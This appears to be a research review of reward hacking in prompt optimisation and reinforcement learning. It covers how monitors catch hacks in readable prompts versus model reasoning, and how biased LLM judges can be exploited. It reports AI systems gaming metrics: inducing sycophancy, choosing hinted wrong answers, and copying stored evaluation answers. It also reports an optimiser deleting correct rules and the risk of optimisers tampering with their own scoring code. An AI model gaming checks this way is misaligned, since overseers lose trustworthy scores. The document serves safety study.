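The researchers also calculated a "true" score that the optimiser never received. On hinted questions, this score always rewards the correct answer. The task model was Qwen3-30B-A3B throughout, and GEPA's reflection model was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model as GEPA did.

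One of the optimised prompts for the hinted questions scored 0.90 on the flawed metric, but its true score was 0.38. With this prompt, the model gave the hinted wrong answer on 98% of the hinted test questions. The exploit generalised, so this was not overfitting.

All three hacks are simple enough for a model to carry out without first writing out its reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll chose them for that reason, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is weakest on such hacks. For complicated coding exploits, they expect prompts to reveal about as much as written reasoning, but not necessarily more.

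### Hacks in plain text

For each test response that hacked the metric, a monitor (another language model) read either GEPA's prompt or the reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning, and judged whether that text openly described the hack. The monitor's *recall* is the share of hacked responses for which it judged that the text did.

Among models that hacked often, the monitor's recall was higher for prompts than for reasoning on all three tasks. The gap was widest on the word chain, where recall was 0.93 for most of GEPA's high-hacking prompts and 0.01 for the reasoning. On targeted sycophancy, recall for the reasoning was 0.45, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stronger monitor would have raised it to about 0.75, so the gap on that task may be fairly small.

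Most of these GEPA searches included an explicit request to look for reward hacks, which Biddulph and Carroll added because the reflection models seemed to avoid proposing any. This request makes it less surprising that the resulting prompts describe hacks. In ordinary searches, which lacked the request, recall on the hinted questions was almost the same. But on each of the other two tasks, only one ordinary search reached a hacking rate above 60%, and on the word chain that search's prompts had a recall of 0.32. The evidence that ordinary searches produce prompts that openly describe hacks therefore comes mostly from the hinted questions.

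The monitor also raised some false alarms. In this table, a prompt "caused hacking" if the model hacked on at least 40% of the examples where it could, and "rarely caused it" if the rate was 20% or less.

| Task | Prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that caused hacking | Flagged among prompts that rarely caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 603 of 632 | 85% | 30 of 56 |
| Targeted sycophancy | 36 of 86 | 78% | 2 of 47 |
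| Word chain | 31 of 99 | 87% | 2 of 39 |

Most of the false alarms on the hinted questions were for prompts that did contain an instruction to hack. But the user's message contained the opposite instruction, and the model didn't reliably follow the prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the conflicting line from the user's message, one such prompt's score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

To check the language-model judges, two people each labelled the same 120 items. They agreed with the models on 88% of labels and with each other on 93%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76 and 0.85 respectively. The monitor's clearest misses were on targeted sycophancy, where both people found the hack in 11 of 15 prompts and the monitor found it in 8. The three prompts it missed made agreement with the user depend on the topic or tone of the user's belief instead of the user's trust,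 so a monitor given a description of one hack can miss a similar one.

### Deleting the hack

Biddulph and Carroll then had Gemini 3 Pro edit the prompts to remove whatever induced the hack. The flawed score fell, the true score rose and the model hacked less. On the hinted questions and targeted sycophancy, this worked about equally well whether the editor received a description of the specific hack or only a general definition of reward hacking, but on the word chain the two did not work equally well.

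| Word-chain prompt | True score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

When given only the general definition, the editor kept instructions to omit the self-criticism. Nothing in the prompt shows that users explicitly ask for that criticism, so the instructions look like a harmless formatting choice. A human reviewer who doesn't know the task could easily make the same mistake.

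One of the published word-chain examples seems to contain a second exploit that the editing did not remove. The task requires set phrases, such as idioms, but the edited prompt still includes advice that ordinary word pairs are acceptable and score well. The editor's description of the hack covered only self-criticism. The true score would probably not reveal this exploit either, because half of it comes from the same lenient grader, applied to a trimmed version of the answer.

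Other leftovers are harder to spot. Biddulph and Carroll found that describing the model as something that works with a grading script made it copy the script's answer more often, even when the prompt didn't tell it to. In an earlier version of the word chain, one rule banned weak links and another fixed the chain's length, and neither looked like a hack. The model used a weak link to reach the required length and didn't mention that it was weak.

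Long prompts are harder to review for metric hacks. An automatic shortening procedure cut prompts to under half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the hack was usually just as visible in the shortened prompt.

### What a judge can reward wrongly

The answer to a multi-hop question is often a long report, which no string comparison can score. The usual substitute is a judge, a language model that grades the report against a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

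judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The metric's biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good. Using more examples averages out the noise but not these biases, and an optimiser can learn to write prompts that exploit them.

Wahi saw this happen in production, where a judge compared an agent's explanations of contract problems with those of human reviewers. The judge gave extra weight to certain stock terms, and the optimiser instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding the problems stayed the same. These results come from single runs on small test suites. If both rates come from one suite of fewer than 20 cases, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, but no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the rates probably cover different sets of cases.

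The judges in that study were also wrong about how serious faults were. One gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the error handling as defensive. Another failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, because it hadn't flagged a stray semicolon.

Judges have more opportunities to make such errors when they grade research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that judges often reward freshness, surface detail and elaborate structure instead of the points in the rubric, regardless of which model is judging. In one case, two judges called a film's box-office figure invented because they had misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion, yet they accepted the same figure in the competing report.

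*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) optimised a research system against a score of this kind. An orchestrator assigns searches, other agents read and merge the results, and a writer produces the report. With one-line prompts, the system scored 0.513 on computer-science questions. GEPA raised this to 0.685, and to 0.705 with instructions tailored to the task. Prompts that experts had refined for over a year scored 0.667.

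The rubric supplies only 60% of that score. Another 20% is the share of claims that carry a citation, and 10% is the share of citations that come with a quoted excerpt. As defined, neither citation measure tests whether the source supports the claim, unlike the citation score in the deep-research study by Lumer and colleagues. Together the two measures can add up to 0.30, more than the whole gain of 0.192. Câmara and colleagues report only totals, so it is unclear whether GEPA improved the research or mostly led the writer to cite more often.

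GPT-4.1 Mini was also used for every role in that experiment, including optimiser and judge. Câmara and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge may favour verbose answers or a familiar style, and report no comparison with human ratings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that when a model grades itself on a rubric, its gains may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

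### Comparing judges with people

Human raters also disagree about long reports. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that they agreed with one another 68.44% of the time on DeepResearch Bench, a set of expert-written research questions. A judge that matched one rater much more often than that would be suspect.

Some checks compare verdicts on individual rubric items. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 items from 12 reports. It used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for covered and uncovered items, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used the same measure, with nine experts and 303 responses.

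Other checks compare whole reports. *DEER* (2025) had two experts rate each of 45 reports, then calculated how well the judge's ranking matched theirs within each task. With only three reports per task and no ties, each task's rank correlation must be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the average over 15 tasks is rough. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) adjusted its judge's prompt by hand until the scores were close to those of experts on 120 reports, but the judge's rankings still matched the experts' only 61.11% of the time.

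A tuned judge can also overfit. Wahi tuned one on 15 code directories until it gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them, but it did so on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Most of the reference scores in the full set came from another model, so even the 51.9% is hard to interpret.

None of these checks covers reports written under a prompt that an optimiser has tuned against the judge. A judge may make a certain mistake too rarely to have much effect on agreement for ordinary reports, but an optimiser can make that mistake common. A better test would have people rate reports from the seed prompt and the optimised prompt, without knowing which is which, to check whether they see the same gain as the judge. *PReMISE* (2026) lists signs that raters could look for, including invented citations and elaborate formatting around thin content.

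### Readable prompts as a safeguard

The summary post for an earlier version of Biddulph and Carroll's paper, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, calls prompt optimisation a form of "legible learning", in which what a system learns is recorded as text that people can read. Someone can compare two versions of a prompt, delete a bad rule or restore the earlier version. In one of Wahi's cases, a data bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to fit those labels. A lawyer could have caught the deletions by comparing the two versions.

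Prompt optimisation may be most convincing as a way to look for loopholes in a metric before training a model with reinforcement learning. Asking the optimiser to find hacks doesn't weaken the evidence in this use, because finding them is the goal. However, a search that finds none is only weak evidence that none exist, because on two of the three tasks no prompt matched the score that reinforcement learning reached.

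Reading a prompt is a poor way to predict what it will do. Wahi's production system has a language model review every proposed change before adopting it. Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed the review and then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six because the score fell, but a prompt that exploits the metric raises the score, so the same check would miss it.

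An optimised prompt also contains only what the optimiser needed to add. In the early version of the word chain, the task model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to mention self-criticism. If the optimiser can also change code, reviewers have to read more than the prompt. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that such an optimiser can alter the code that runs, scores and records its own candidates.

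Optimising a score doesn't always increase hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent's harness went through many rounds of rewriting and selection by score. The agent's hacking rate on a separate family of programming tasks fell from 55% to 32% (from about 21 of 38 cases to 12). The human-designed agent hacked in 39% of cases.

Some exploits don't appear in the prompt. In Wahi's early tests, agents with file access found stored answers from previous evaluations and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47 on a contract suite. The same system scored 68.1% without that access. The copying was visible in the traces, but it was discovered because the agents passed a badly written test case that required them to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would do without cheating. Wahi now includes such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score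 triggers an investigation.
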